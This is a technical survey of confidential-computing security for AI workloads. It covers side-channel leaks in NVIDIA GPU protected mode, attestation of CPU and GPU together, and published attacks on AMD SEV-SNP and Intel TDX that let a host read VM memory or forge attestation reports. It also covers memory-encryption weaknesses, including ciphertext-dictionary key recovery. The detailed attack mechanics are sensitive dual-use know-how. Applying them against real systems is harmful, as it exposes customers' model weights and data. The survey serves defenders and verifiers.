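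**Small memory transfers.** The driver also moves small blocks of data to and from the same controller. The researchers timed 4,394 of these transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the life of one VM. Blocks of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed time needed to issue the command outweighed the time needed to move the data. Blocks of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An owner who times the commands could therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones without decrypting anything. The signal is coarse and comes from the driver's own transfers, whereas models and user data normally travel through the copy engines.

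**Fault reports.** When a program tries to use memory it has no right to, the GPU records a fault. In protected mode, the GPU keeps these records in its own protected memory and puts an encrypted copy in shared memory for the driver. The researchers wrote a program that caused faults on purpose and found that the only leak was a pointer, visible in a control register, that advances with every new fault. The owner can therefore see that a fault has happened. Faults are rare, and Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low.

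**Unified memory.** CUDA programs can treat the processor's memory and the GPU's memory as one address space, while a driver moves data between the two as needed. Normally this driver writes lists of commands into memory that both chips can access, and the GPU runs them from there. In protected mode neither chip can reach the other's private memory, so NVIDIA had to build a more elaborate procedure:

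1. The driver sends signed commands to SEC2, the GPU's security controller, through shared memory.
2. SEC2 checks the signatures and sets up 16 pairs of channels whose command queues lie in the GPU's protected memory.
3. For each later job, the driver encrypts a list of commands and leaves it in shared memory. One channel of a pair fetches the list, decrypts it into protected memory and starts it. The other channel keeps track of progress.

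The first step is the weak point because SEC2's own queue stays in shared memory and the pointers in it are not encrypted or signed. An owner could change a pointer so that SEC2 reads a different list of commands. SEC2 should still reject any commands without a valid signature, so Gu and colleagues count this as a partial loss of integrity and do not claim that an owner could run their own code.

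**Memory wiping.** The driver signs the commands that tell SEC2 to wipe released GPU memory but does not encrypt them, so the owner can read them but cannot change them without SEC2 detecting it. SEC2's completion signal has no protection. SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but cannot encrypt, and Gu and colleagues could not find out why NVIDIA designed it that way. An owner who forged the completion signal might get the driver to treat memory as wiped before it has been, but the researchers did not show that anyone could recover data this way. Recent drivers contain a separate, unused key for encrypting wiping commands, which may mean that NVIDIA intends to encrypt them later.

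**CUDA.** The sixth path matters most to customers because it carries their data and model weights, the programs that run on the GPU, and those programs' launch settings. It is also the path that Gu and colleagues could not judge, because most of the work happens in closed code. Using a modified OpenSSL library, they saw CUDA use keys for the copy engines and SEC2, as expected if it encrypts its traffic, but they could not tell whether it encrypts everything that needs encryption. They describe how each kind of data should travel but label that description as speculation.

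Leaks of this kind deserve attention because researchers have reconstructed neural networks by watching traffic on the memory and PCIe buses, in work from 2020 and 2021 cited by Gu and colleagues. Encryption now hides most of what those attacks relied on. The timing and order of driver activity are mainly what remain visible, and nobody has shown that they are enough to reconstruct a model. They are even less useful to an owner who wants to deceive a verifier, because none of the six findings exposes an attestation key or lets the owner change the measurements in a report.

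The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. They recommend encrypting the queue information as well as the messages, and either making transfers take constant time or adding random delays. They also see a more general problem with the staging buffer, because developers have to decide whether each piece of data passing through it needs protection, and can overlook some. Direct access over an encrypted PCIe link would remove much of that risk, but as of NVIDIA's R590 driver, both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still depended on the staging buffer.

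### Checking the processor and the GPU together

Gu and colleagues used their own machine, which had AMD processors. The Greek security company CENSUS tested Intel TDX with an H100 on Google Cloud, where it had early access, for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). Its engineers found that the driver's store of session keys had 112 slots, with 44 in use. Gu and colleagues also counted 44 keys. CENSUS was mainly interested in attestation, particularly whether a customer could check the processor and the GPU as one system.

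A customer needs to know that the two reports come from the same machine. Intel's attestation service offered a combined check, but it did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS connected the two by hand:

1. The customer sends a random number to a program in the confidential VM. The program creates a new key pair and a certificate for it.
2. The VM requests a TDX report that contains the random number and a hash of the certificate. The customer checks Intel's signature, the measurements and both of these values.
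3. The customer opens an encrypted connection using that certificate. Only the VM that the report describes should have the matching private key.
4. Over this connection, the program confirms that the GPU is in protected mode and not in developer mode. It then has NVIDIA's service check the GPU and passes the signed result to the customer.
5. The customer checks the result and uploads the workload over the same connection.

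In this design, the program in the VM chooses the random number for the GPU's report. The customer therefore relies on that program to request a fresh report from the right GPU. The customer's only evidence that the program is genuine is the processor's attestation. If an attacker breaks the processor's TEE, the GPU's report loses much of its value, even though its signature is still valid.

The NVIDIA driver depends on the processor in the same way. CENSUS points out that the GPU's report covers firmware and names the driver's version, but does not prove that the driver is unmodified. A tampered driver could interfere with the key exchange and load genuine firmware into the GPU. To rule this out, the VM needs a mechanism that checks its files against known hashes, and the processor's report has to cover that mechanism.

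A processor report is useful only to someone who knows which measurements to expect, and CENSUS found that outsiders could work out some of these values but not others. Its engineers built their own Ubuntu image, calculated in advance what one measurement register should contain, and got an exact match. They also rebuilt Intel's Quoting Enclave for TDX from source, and its hash matched that of Intel's signed version. (A TDX virtual machine cannot sign its own reports, so an SGX enclave on the same platform signs them, and TDX attestation inherits some of SGX's weaknesses.) They could not reproduce the two components that matter more for isolation. Google signs the firmware that starts the VM but does not publish its source code. Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module, the software that separates confidential VMs from the hypervisor, and compare the result. A verifier can therefore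 confirm that the module's hash is the one Intel expects, but must trust Intel about what the module does.

The engineers also concluded that Intel could forge a report. Intel can derive the private key that certifies a machine's attestation key, so it could sign false measurements and the certificate chain would still look valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely. A commercial customer can probably accept this risk, but a government that uses attestation to check a rival's data centres would have to consider which government has authority over Intel.

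Customers can increase this dependence without noticing. Intel's Trust Authority service checks a TDX report and returns a signed verdict. A customer who accepts the verdict without comparing it with the original report is trusting an online service instead of the hardware they meant to trust. During testing, CENSUS found a bug that illustrated this danger and reported it to Intel.

CENSUS also compared two ways of storing the key to a VM's encrypted disk. The first uses an outside key service, and the VM must pass attestation each time it requests the key. The customer can stop releasing the key once a flaw becomes known, such as after a break like the one in Secret Network. The second method creates the key inside the VM and ties it to the VM's measured state. This works without a network connection, but nobody can revoke the key from outside if the customer stops trusting the machine.

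CENSUS could not turn on Multi-Instance GPU, the NVIDIA feature that divides a GPU among several customers, in the confidential VM and did not establish why. This limitation may have helped security. According to Gu and colleagues, most published attacks on the inside of NVIDIA GPUs assume that the attacker and the victim share direct access to the same GPU. When a whole GPU is reserved for one VM, an attacker cannot share that access without first getting into the VM.

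### What NVIDIA has fixed

NVIDIA has patched flaws in several components that the protected mode uses or runs beside, although the published descriptions do not mention the mode. On 4 March 2025 NVIDIA issued a bulletin on two flaws in its eight-GPU Hopper boards. The more serious one, rated 8.1 out of 10, was in the board's management controller. According to an advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council, an attacker with administrator rights on the server's management controller could also take over the board's controller, run code on it and tamper with data. A server's owner normally has those rights. The protected mode treats such controllers as hostile, so this flaw should not by itself have exposed a protected workload, but it gave an attacker a stronger foothold on the same board as the GPUs.

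The other flaw was in the GPU's firmware. A customer with access to a GPU could put it into a bad state and make it unusable, according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). This flaw affects availability, which the protected mode does not guarantee. Firmware version 1.6.0 fixed both flaws.

A firmware flaw that NVIDIA disclosed on 4 September 2025 bears more directly on the protected mode's guarantees, which rely on keeping debugging closed. A wrong setting could let an attacker choose an unsafe level of debugging access. NVIDIA named only loss of service as a possible result. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 4.2, with a small effect on integrity and none on confidentiality. RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) lists affected versions up to 1.7.1 on Hopper systems and 1.2.0 on Blackwell systems. *CVE-2025-23302 Detail*, from the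 US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the same problem in another component, the LS10. NVIDIA's R580 release notes require at least Hopper firmware 1.8.0 for an H100 or H200 in single-GPU protected mode, so an operator who follows them is no longer running an affected version.

The software that checks attestation reports has had flaws too. In March 2026, NVIDIA released version 2.6.5 of its attestation kit and local verifier, which fixed "minor security vulnerabilities", according to the *Releases* page for its attestation tools. NVIDIA did not describe the vulnerabilities there, so users could not judge whether an older verifier might have accepted a bad report. Later that month, NVIDIA announced that it would end support for these Python tools on 15 September 2026 and directed users to a newer version in C++. Anyone who runs their own verifier, as an isolated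 site has to, needs to track such changes as carefully as the GPU's operator tracks firmware updates.

Attestation can also fail on a working GPU. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics permanently disable faulty memory channels by setting fuses in the chip, which changes the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA warned that drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation reports a mismatch. The company says this is not a vulnerability, and a newer driver fixes it. Until the operator installs one, a verifier has to reject the GPU or make an exception for it, and a careless exception could also let through a tampered GPU.

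When CENSUS used driver version 565 instead of the 550 series specified in the deployment guide, the VM's operating system crashed. Operators who stay on an approved version to avoid such crashes may miss security fixes. In May 2026 NVIDIA patched a display driver flaw rated 8.8 for severity. The driver could reuse memory it had already released, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)*, which lists the standard Linux drivers for data-centre GPUs among those affected. An attacker must already be able to run code on the machine to exploit the flaw. In a forum post titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a supplier to a financial company asked NVIDIA whether servers on a closed network had to install the patch.

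A closed network does not fully protect a confidential VM, because a program inside the VM could still exploit a flaw in the driver. The driver holds the GPU's session keys, so the program may not need to break any encryption. Such flaws are becoming more frequent, or at least researchers are finding more of them. The tracking site stack.watch counted 418 vulnerabilities across all NVIDIA products by early November 2026, compared with 174 in the whole of 2025.

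## Software attacks on the host's confidential VM, 2023 to 2026

A program inside a confidential VM can attack the GPU driver directly, but the server's owner first has to get past Intel's or AMD's protection. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers got past these protections many times using only software. Most of the attacks described here broke AMD's SEV-SNP, and several corrupted the same table in memory while the server was starting.

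### What a broken VM gives an attacker on the GPU side

How much an attacker gains depends on whether they can read the VM, write to it or forge its attestation report.

An attacker with read access to the VM can take the GPU's session keys but often won't need them, because the VM holds the model weights, prompts and results in plaintext.

With write access, attackers can also change the driver or the customer's program and make the GPU do other work. The GPU accepts the new commands because they come from its own driver and are protected with the right keys. If the attackers make the change after the attestation check, the processor's and GPU's reports were both accurate when the customer read them.

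The most useful ability for an attacker is forging the processor's report. They can then start a VM with any software and pass it off as the approved software. The attached GPU is genuine and supplies a genuine report, so a key service that checks both reports will give the attacker's software the key to the model weights. Forgery is also the main concern for a verifier who wants to know what a data centre is computing. The data centre's owner can already read their own data, so the attack useful to them is one that falsifies the reports.

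None of these attacks exposes a key inside the GPU, so the attacker still cannot forge the GPU's own report. Researchers demonstrated the attacks only on the VM. The consequences for the GPU follow from how NVIDIA's design relies on the VM.

### Lost writes, single steps and forged microcode

CacheWarp, which a team including researchers from the German institute CISPA published in November 2023, let a hypervisor undo a VM's most recent writes. A processor holds new data in its cache before copying it to memory. On an AMD server, a hypervisor could pause a VM between two steps and use INVD, an old instruction that empties the cache without copying anything. The VM then continued with outdated values. For example, a variable that recorded whether a user was logged in could revert to its earlier value. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker could redirect a program, break into an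 encrypted VM and gain higher privileges inside it. AMD corrected the flaw with new microcode for processors with SEV-SNP, but did not fix the older versions of SEV, which were never designed to guarantee that memory stays unaltered.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026), from CISPA, exploited a related weakness in the part of an AMD core that tracks the stack, where a program stores its return addresses and local variables. By shifting a VM's position in the stack, the researchers could make it compute a faulty signature and recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key from that one signature. They could also bypass password checks and run code in the VM's kernel. The attack relies on hyperthreading, which cloud providers often leave on. AMD again issued a microcode update.

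TDXdown (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) targeted Intel's TDX. A hypervisor can interrupt a VM so often that it executes one instruction at a time, which makes side channels much easier to read. To prevent this, the TDX module, which isolates confidential VMs, measures the time between interruptions and steps in when the intervals appear too short. TDXdown misled the module about the elapsed time and single-stepped the VM anyway. It also showed that the countermeasure leaked the number of instructions the VM had executed. It used these leaks to attack signature code whose behaviour depended slightly on a secret number, in the widely used cryptographic libraries wolfSSL and OpenSSL.

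Intel corrected the timing check in an update to the TDX module. TDXdown is a much weaker attack than CacheWarp, because it works only against programs whose execution varies with their secrets and does not let the attacker change the VM. The AES keys that protect GPU traffic are a harder target, since the processor's AES instructions run the same way whatever the key.

In early 2025 Google disclosed EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode. A processor should load only microcode that AMD has signed. To save space, it stores a short fingerprint of AMD's public key and checks the public key in each update against that fingerprint. AMD had computed the fingerprints with AES-CMAC, which is safe for this purpose only if the AES-CMAC key stays secret. AMD had taken that key from a published example and used it across many processors. Google's researchers could therefore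 construct a different public key with the same fingerprint and sign their own microcode. They demonstrated this by making the processor's random number generator return 4 every time.

An attacker who controls the microcode can defeat the protection of any VM on the machine. The attack required administrator rights on the host, which a server's owner has. AMD released a microcode update that replaced the faulty check. On some platforms, AMD also updated the SEV firmware so that a customer could confirm through attestation that the machine had the fix.

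### The table that records who owns memory

Encryption keeps a hypervisor from reading a VM's memory, but does not stop it from putting back an old encrypted page or moving pages around. AMD's SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory. Each entry records who owns the page and where it belongs in the VM's address space, and the hardware blocks any access that does not match. A separate unit, the IOMMU, checks memory accesses from devices such as network cards and GPUs against the same table.

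The AMD Secure Processor, the small core that manages SEV, fills in the ownership table when the server starts. It also keeps a page of metadata for each VM. This page contains both the measurement that goes into the VM's attestation report and a policy that sets, among other things, whether the hypervisor may debug the VM. If debugging is on, the hypervisor can have the Secure Processor decrypt or rewrite any part of the VM's memory. The Secure Processor encrypts the metadata page, but only the ownership table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it.

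The table is stored in ordinary memory, and some of its own entries protect the pages it occupies. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, call this a catch-22 because those entries cannot protect the table until the Secure Processor has written them. Until then, something else has to keep the hypervisor out of those pages.

Google's 2022 review of AMD's design, *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues), had already included an "RMP degradation attack" against this table. It also proposed tampering with the metadata page to turn on debugging, which later attackers did. *All Your Secrets Belong to Us* (Dohrmann, 2024) presented exploits for two firmware bugs that broke SEV-SNP.

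RMPocalypse, which Schlüter and Shinde of ETH Zurich made public in October 2025, exploited the switch from a temporary barrier to the table's own protection. The barrier keeps the main processor cores out of the table's memory while the Secure Processor sets the table up. The Secure Processor then lifts the barrier, and the cores start enforcing the table. But if the hypervisor wrote to that memory before setup, those changes may still be waiting in the cache. According to the project page, the hardware checks a write before it enters the cache and treats anything already there as allowed. Once the barrier is gone, the cores can copy the old changes into memory and overwrite the new table.

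The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that changing eight bytes is enough to compromise the whole table, because the attacker can alter the entries that protect the rest. They tested the attack on AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. According to SecurityWeek, they turned on debugging for production VMs, faked attestation, restored old register contents and injected code. AMD sent patches to server makers to distribute as BIOS updates, and Microsoft said it was working on a fix for its AMD-based confidential computing clusters in Azure.

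### Fabricked sends the table's entries nowhere

An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by a network that AMD calls Infinity Fabric. This network carries each memory request to either main memory or a device. Devices have their own address ranges, and routing rules determine which requests go to which device.

The Secure Processor sets the routes to main memory, but the BIOS sets the routes to devices because only the motherboard's maker knows what is plugged in where. SEV-SNP treats the BIOS as hostile, so the BIOS is supposed to send the Secure Processor a request to lock the routing settings before the operating system starts. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) modified a motherboard's BIOS to omit that request. The server started normally with SEV-SNP on, and the hypervisor could still change the device routes.

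This should have been harmless, because SEV-SNP keeps nothing important in device memory. To test it, the researchers gave a device route the same addresses as part of main memory. The main cores ignored the overlap and read the correct data. But when the researchers overlapped the ownership table in the same way, the IOMMU and the Secure Processor followed the device route. The researchers then pointed the route to a place where no device responded and started SEV-SNP. The fabric discarded the entries that the Secure Processor wrote, so the table in main memory kept whatever the hypervisor had put there beforehand, and those contents became the official record of who owned which page.

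Once it controlled the table, the hypervisor could overwrite the metadata page of any VM. It could not read the encrypted policy or choose a new one, but it could replace the relevant 16-byte block with different ciphertext. The block then decrypted to effectively random bits, so the debugging bit was on half the time and an attacker should need two tries on average. In 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds. The attacker could then read and write all of the VM's memory, and the VM could not detect the failed tries.

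Attesting again later, as NVIDIA recommends for its GPUs, might not help much. A new report would include the altered policy, but the VM's request for a report passes through the hypervisor, which could restore the original bytes before forwarding the request.

Forging attestation was simpler. The researchers started a harmless VM and saved its encrypted measurement from the metadata page. They then started a malicious VM and copied the saved measurement into its metadata page just before the malicious VM requested a report. The Secure Processor signed the false measurement with its real key, and the report matched that of the harmless VM. The attack worked every time. Key revocation doesn't prevent it, because the attacker never steals a key.

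The team tested only one processor, a 16-core Zen 5 EPYC 9135, because it had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. It did not try the attack on rented cloud machines, because providers restrict BIOS changes and a mistake could have disabled the hardware. AMD's advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, attributes the problem to a missing check in the Secure Processor's firmware on some Zen 5 products and rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10. According to Tom's Hardware, the advisory also lists firmware for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

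The attack requires control of the BIOS, which makes it less likely to come from a hacker who has broken into a hypervisor. This requirement is less of an obstacle to the company that runs the data centre. Some motherboards only start a BIOS signed by the maker, but SEV-SNP does not check whether a board has this safeguard. Schlüter and colleagues point out that large cloud providers often use custom motherboards.

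The researchers attribute Fabricked to two faults. First, the Secure Processor did not check whether the BIOS had locked the routing settings. New firmware can correct this, but checking the lock alone would not be enough, because a hostile BIOS could create the overlapping route and then lock it in place. The Secure Processor therefore has to lock the settings and then rebuild its own map of memory. Second, the Secure Processor's requests for main memory follow device routes at all. The researchers could not tell whether this was a hardware bug, intended behaviour or a signal lost on the way, or whether correcting it would take a new generation of processors.

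### BreakFAST and Staleus attack a running server

The ETH Zurich group soon found that it could also interfere with the Secure Processor after startup, without modifying the BIOS. BreakFAST uses devices built into the processor chip, such as the one that manages power. A hypervisor can move such a device's address range so that it overlaps with main memory, but it lacks the privilege to change the device's important settings. AMD's fabric has privilege levels from 0, the highest, to 7, and the Secure Processor has level 0 while the hypervisor has level 7.

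*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) uses a confused deputy attack, in which the Secure Processor makes the changes for the attacker. The attacker first moves a device's address range over the addresses of a VM's memory, then requests a routine operation on that memory. The Secure Processor's write goes to the device instead of memory, with the processor's full privileges.

One of these devices provides a movable window onto the processor's whole configuration space, which the team used to switch off the IOMMU's protection of VM memory. Any device with direct memory access could then read and change a confidential VM's memory. The team then forged attestation and turned on debugging. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), the group's page on the attack, reports that every attempt succeeded on an EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135 (Zen 5). The result is directly relevant to GPU servers because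 the H100 server that Gu and colleagues examined also had Zen 4 processors.

Normally, when the Secure Processor reads or writes memory, the hardware first checks whether a main core holds a newer copy in its cache. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found a setting that lets the hypervisor turn this check off. The Secure Processor and the main cores can then read different contents at the same address, even though nothing has been redirected.

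The researchers used this to create a false metadata page. They first ran a VM with debugging allowed and saved its encrypted metadata page. After starting the customer's VM, they placed the saved copy in the cache and had the Secure Processor create a new metadata page at the same address. The Secure Processor wrote a correct page to memory, but when the cache emptied, the saved copy overwrote that page. The hypervisor then had a second, valid-looking metadata page that permitted debugging of the customer's VM.

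An attacker could also make a VM lose its own writes. In one test, a program asked the Linux kernel for random numbers, and the attack erased them before the program could use them. This left the program with whatever its memory had held before, so any cryptographic keys it generated could have been predictable.

XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports that the attack needs only control of the hypervisor and works every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors the group tested. On Zen 3, changing what seemed to be the equivalent setting had no effect.

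### Mior gives the Secure Processor a false table to read

In November 2026 the group published Mior, another attack on the table at startup. It sends the Secure Processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls, whereas in Fabricked the writes disappeared. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers used a card because they believe that the Secure Processor reads its entries back to check them. A card can store the entries and return them, so startup finishes without an error.

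Meanwhile, part of the real table in main memory was never filled in. The missing entries include the one that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor can rewrite the table's protections. The researchers then proceeded much as in Fabricked. They turned on debugging for a VM that had it disabled, and the Secure Processor decrypted and rewrote that VM's memory at their request. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. In a separate test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software.

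Both tests also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional SEV-SNP feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory. It guards against attacks that infer secrets by watching which encrypted values repeat. Schlüter and colleagues cite two such attacks that recovered neural network weights and users' inputs. Ciphertext hiding does not help against Mior, because the hypervisor can get the Secure Processor to decrypt the memory.

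The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, and the server must contain a PCIe device with suitable memory. The team changed the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked. A GPU server already contains many PCIe cards, but a GPU in protected mode would block the host from its memory, so the attacker would have to use another card or a GPU with protected mode off.

The researchers tested Mior on only one processor, again an EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially vulnerable but had no setup that let them change the BIOS on those generations. The 1,000 successes therefore show that the attack is reliable on that chip, but not how many other processors it affects. AMD lists new SEV firmware for Mior and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December 2026.

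XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the method as corrupting the fabric's routing "yet again", but the researchers consider Mior a separate flaw from Fabricked and say the fix for Fabricked does not affect it. Mior also worked on firmware from before that fix.

### SKYFALL reads what an earlier fix left behind

SKYFALL, published in the same week as Mior by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, builds on transient scheduler attacks rather than tampering with the ownership table. These attacks exploit a group of flaws in AMD processors, disclosed in July 2025, that let an attacker use small differences in how long instructions take to learn data they should not be able to read.

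To save time, an AMD core guesses where data is in its innermost cache before it has finished working out the data's physical address. It bases the guess on a short hash of the address, and different addresses can have the same hash. Earlier attacks used only hashes of virtual addresses, which ordinary programs use. According to *SKYFALL*, the processor also makes these hashes for physical addresses and for some of its internal memory. An attacker can choose a virtual address whose hash matches that of protected data, so that the core briefly selects the protected data instead.

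AMD's 2025 mitigations include cleaning up data that an attacker might otherwise sample, but the researchers found a case that the mitigations did not cover. While starting a VM, the processor loads part of the VM's saved state into its cache. If the hypervisor deliberately makes the start fail, the processor skips the usual cleanup, and the hypervisor can then read the data left in the cache.

The team used SKYFALL to recover a VM's register values and disk encryption key. To get the key, they modified the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, which a real attacker could not do. They argue that an attacker could instead step through the VM with SEV-Step, an existing tool, until the key appeared. SKYFALL can also read the VM's memory to a limited extent, and the team used it to extract decrypted microcode and protected data belonging to the server's firmware.

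The GPU's session keys could also be at risk, because they pass through the processor's registers when the VM encrypts its traffic to the GPU. The published tests do not cover this case. SKYFALL does not let an attacker change a VM or forge its report, so it threatens a customer's secrets far more than it threatens a verifier. AMD assigned it CVE-2026-40671 and is fixing it through microcode and platform firmware.

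### Separate bugs or a flaw in the design

Five of the attacks interfere with the Secure Processor's use of main memory.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What goes wrong | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Old cached data overwrites the table | Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | The table's entries disappear | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Writes meant for memory change the chip's settings | Zen 4 and 5 |
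| Staleus | Hypervisor | Old cached data overwrites a VM's metadata page | Zen 4 and 5 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | The table's entries go to the device | Zen 5 |

It is reasonable to treat the five attacks as separate bugs, because they exploit different mechanisms in different parts of the chip and AMD has fixed them separately. A missing check on a lock is an ordinary programming mistake. The same few people at ETH Zurich worked on all five, so the cluster partly reflects where one group chose to look. AMD made the search easier by publishing the source of its Secure Processor firmware and chip startup code.

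Giersfeld and colleagues call the weaknesses in the fabric "systemic", and Schlüter and Shinde trace Staleus to an architectural flaw that lets software on the main cores change how data travels to and from the most privileged part of the system. Schlüter and Shinde argue that AMD should forbid all such changes, because blocking one setting would stop only one attack. They found four other settings that let a hypervisor redirect the Secure Processor's requests. Their attempts to use these ended in timeouts, but they think someone who knew the chip better might succeed.

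Nobody outside AMD can easily check how many such settings remain. Schlüter and Shinde counted about 8.6 million configuration registers on the Zen 5 processor that returned a meaningful value to the hypervisor. Many accesses crash the machine, and a restart takes around five minutes. If every access crashed it, testing one of the 4,096 blocks of registers would take two and a half years.

The evidence favours the design explanation for the four attacks on the fabric. Better programming might have prevented any one of them, but all four depend on the Secure Processor trusting paths that a hostile hypervisor or BIOS can change. RMPocalypse fits this explanation less well because it exploits the order of setup steps. But like Fabricked and Mior, it involves another feature of the design, a table that has to protect itself while stored in ordinary memory.

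Intel's TDX has no equivalent of the Secure Processor as its root of trust, and XCA states that Staleus does not apply to it. It is harder to judge whether TDX has comparable weaknesses elsewhere. Intel also distrusts the BIOS and uses its own signed code to check the machine's configuration, but Schlüter and colleagues abandoned their attempt to study that code because it was closed and undocumented. In 2023, Google reviewers considered the threat of a hostile BIOS and found no weakness, but noted that they had little documentation. The shorter list of attacks on Intel in this period is therefore weak evidence that TDX is safer.

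AMD's patches can protect better against these attacks than against the 2021 voltage glitch, which exposed the secrets used to derive AMD's attestation keys. Fabricked and Mior need the Secure Processor to run vulnerable firmware, and they do not reveal its signing key. Once AMD has raised the version number for a fix, a verifier can rule out that attack by refusing reports from older firmware. If the design is at fault, the verifier should also expect similar flaws to be found later in firmware it has already accepted.

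## Reading and rewriting encrypted memory with cheap hardware, December 2024 to October 2025

AMD could counter the attacks on its ownership table with new firmware, but neither AMD nor Intel can fix weaknesses in memory encryption this way, because a fixed circuit inside the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory modules. Between December 2024 and October 2025, university researchers published four attacks that exploited these weaknesses by tampering with the modules or the wires leading to them. The equipment cost between about $10 and $1,000. In the last of the four, TEE.fail, researchers forged attestation reports for Intel's TDX and passed off another computer's GPU as their own.

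### What server processors gave up to protect more memory

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules plugged into the motherboard, where anyone who opens the case can reach them. Even if the data is encrypted, that person can overwrite it, or copy it and put the old copy back later. The processor needs an integrity check to detect overwriting, and it needs freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written, to detect an old copy.

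Intel's original SGX, built for PCs, had all of these protections. Each time the processor wrote a piece of data to memory, it increased a counter for that piece and mixed the counter into the encryption. The same value therefore looked different each time it was written, and old data no longer matched the current counter. The counters were too large to keep inside the processor, so SGX stored them in memory too, where an attacker could put back an old counter along with the old data. SGX prevented this with an integrity tree, in which a further counter protected each group of counters, another protected each group of those, and so on up to a top level that never left the chip.

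The tree slows memory access more as memory grows, because the processor may have to check a counter at every level before it can use the data. If each counter covers eight below it, 512 megabytes of memory, or about 8 million pieces of 64 bytes, needs a tree with eight levels. A terabyte, or about 17 billion pieces, needs twelve. The counters and check values also take up memory that customers could otherwise use.

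Cloud customers wanted to protect whole virtual machines, which need far more memory than a single program. Intel switched to simpler encryption on its servers to raise the memory limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to *Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026). AMD made a similar choice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) note that Intel's TDX, Intel's Scalable SGX (the server version of SGX) and AMD's SEV-SNP all lack freshness. They compare the encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from being written, the owner later reads the old line and can't tell that it is out of date.

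TDX kept a little more protection than the others. It can store a 28-bit check value with each piece of data, in space that memory modules normally use for error correction. The check value detects crude tampering but includes no counter, so an attacker who can restore old data along with its check value will not be detected.

Without the tree, the processor relies on access control to keep attackers away from the encrypted data. According to *When Memory Lies*, a talk on the BadRAM attack, the weaker encryption makes strong access control necessary. But the processor enforces access control internally, so it doesn't stop someone with physical access to the memory module.

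### What repeated ciphertext gives away

Server TEEs encrypt memory with AES in a mode called XTS, or a close relative called XEX. The processor encrypts each 16-byte block like this:

ciphertext = E(plaintext ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E is the AES cipher with a secret key, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and T is a value the processor computes from the block's physical address. Because T depends on the address, the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. But the formula doesn't change over time, so a program that writes the same data to the same address twice sends the same ciphertext over the wires both times. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting physical attacks, identifies this deterministic encryption as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

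An attacker can use the repeats to recover a secret without breaking AES. Suppose a program works through a secret number two bits at a time. For each pair of bits, it copies one of four values from a table to the same address. The attacker first watches the program write values that the attacker already knows, and makes a dictionary (the ciphertexts here are invented):

| Secret bits | Value the program copies | Ciphertext on the wires |
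|---|---|---|
| 00 | Table entry 0 | 3F A1 … |
| 01 | Table entry 1 | 90 7C … |
| 10 | Table entry 2 | 5D 02 … |
| 11 | Table entry 3 | C8 E6 … |

Later the program uses its secret number, and the attacker records 5D 02, then 90 7C, then 90 7C again, then C8 E6. The attacker looks these up and gets 10, 01, 01 and 11, so the secret number is 10010111 in binary, or 151.

Programmers of cryptographic software write constant-time code, which takes the same steps whatever the secret is, to defend against attackers who measure time or watch which addresses a program uses. This defence does not help here, because the program still has to write different values for different secrets.

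Real signing software works in much the same way as the example. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that Intel uses for attestation, the signer picks a new secret number k for every signature and multiplies a public point on a curve by it, usually with the help of a table. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If z is the hash of the signed message and d is the private key, then, in the scheme's modular arithmetic:

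s = (z + r·d) / k

The values r, s and z are public. An attacker who also learns k can rearrange the formula to compute the private key from a single signature, as d = (s·k − z) / r.

The method works only when the attacker can list the possible values. A random 256-bit key has far too many, so an attacker could not look up the AES keys that protect traffic to a GPU this way, even if the confidential VM wrote them to memory. The method threatens programs that break a large secret into small pieces, as signing software does.

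### BadRAM makes two addresses lead to the same memory

The BadRAM attack bypassed access control without touching the memory wiring. Every memory module has a small configuration chip that reports the module's size to the processor at startup. PCs have used such chips for around 30 years, and manufacturers often secure them poorly (heise online, *BadRAM*). In *BadRAM*, which they first disclosed in December 2024, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed the chip's contents so that a module reported twice its real size.

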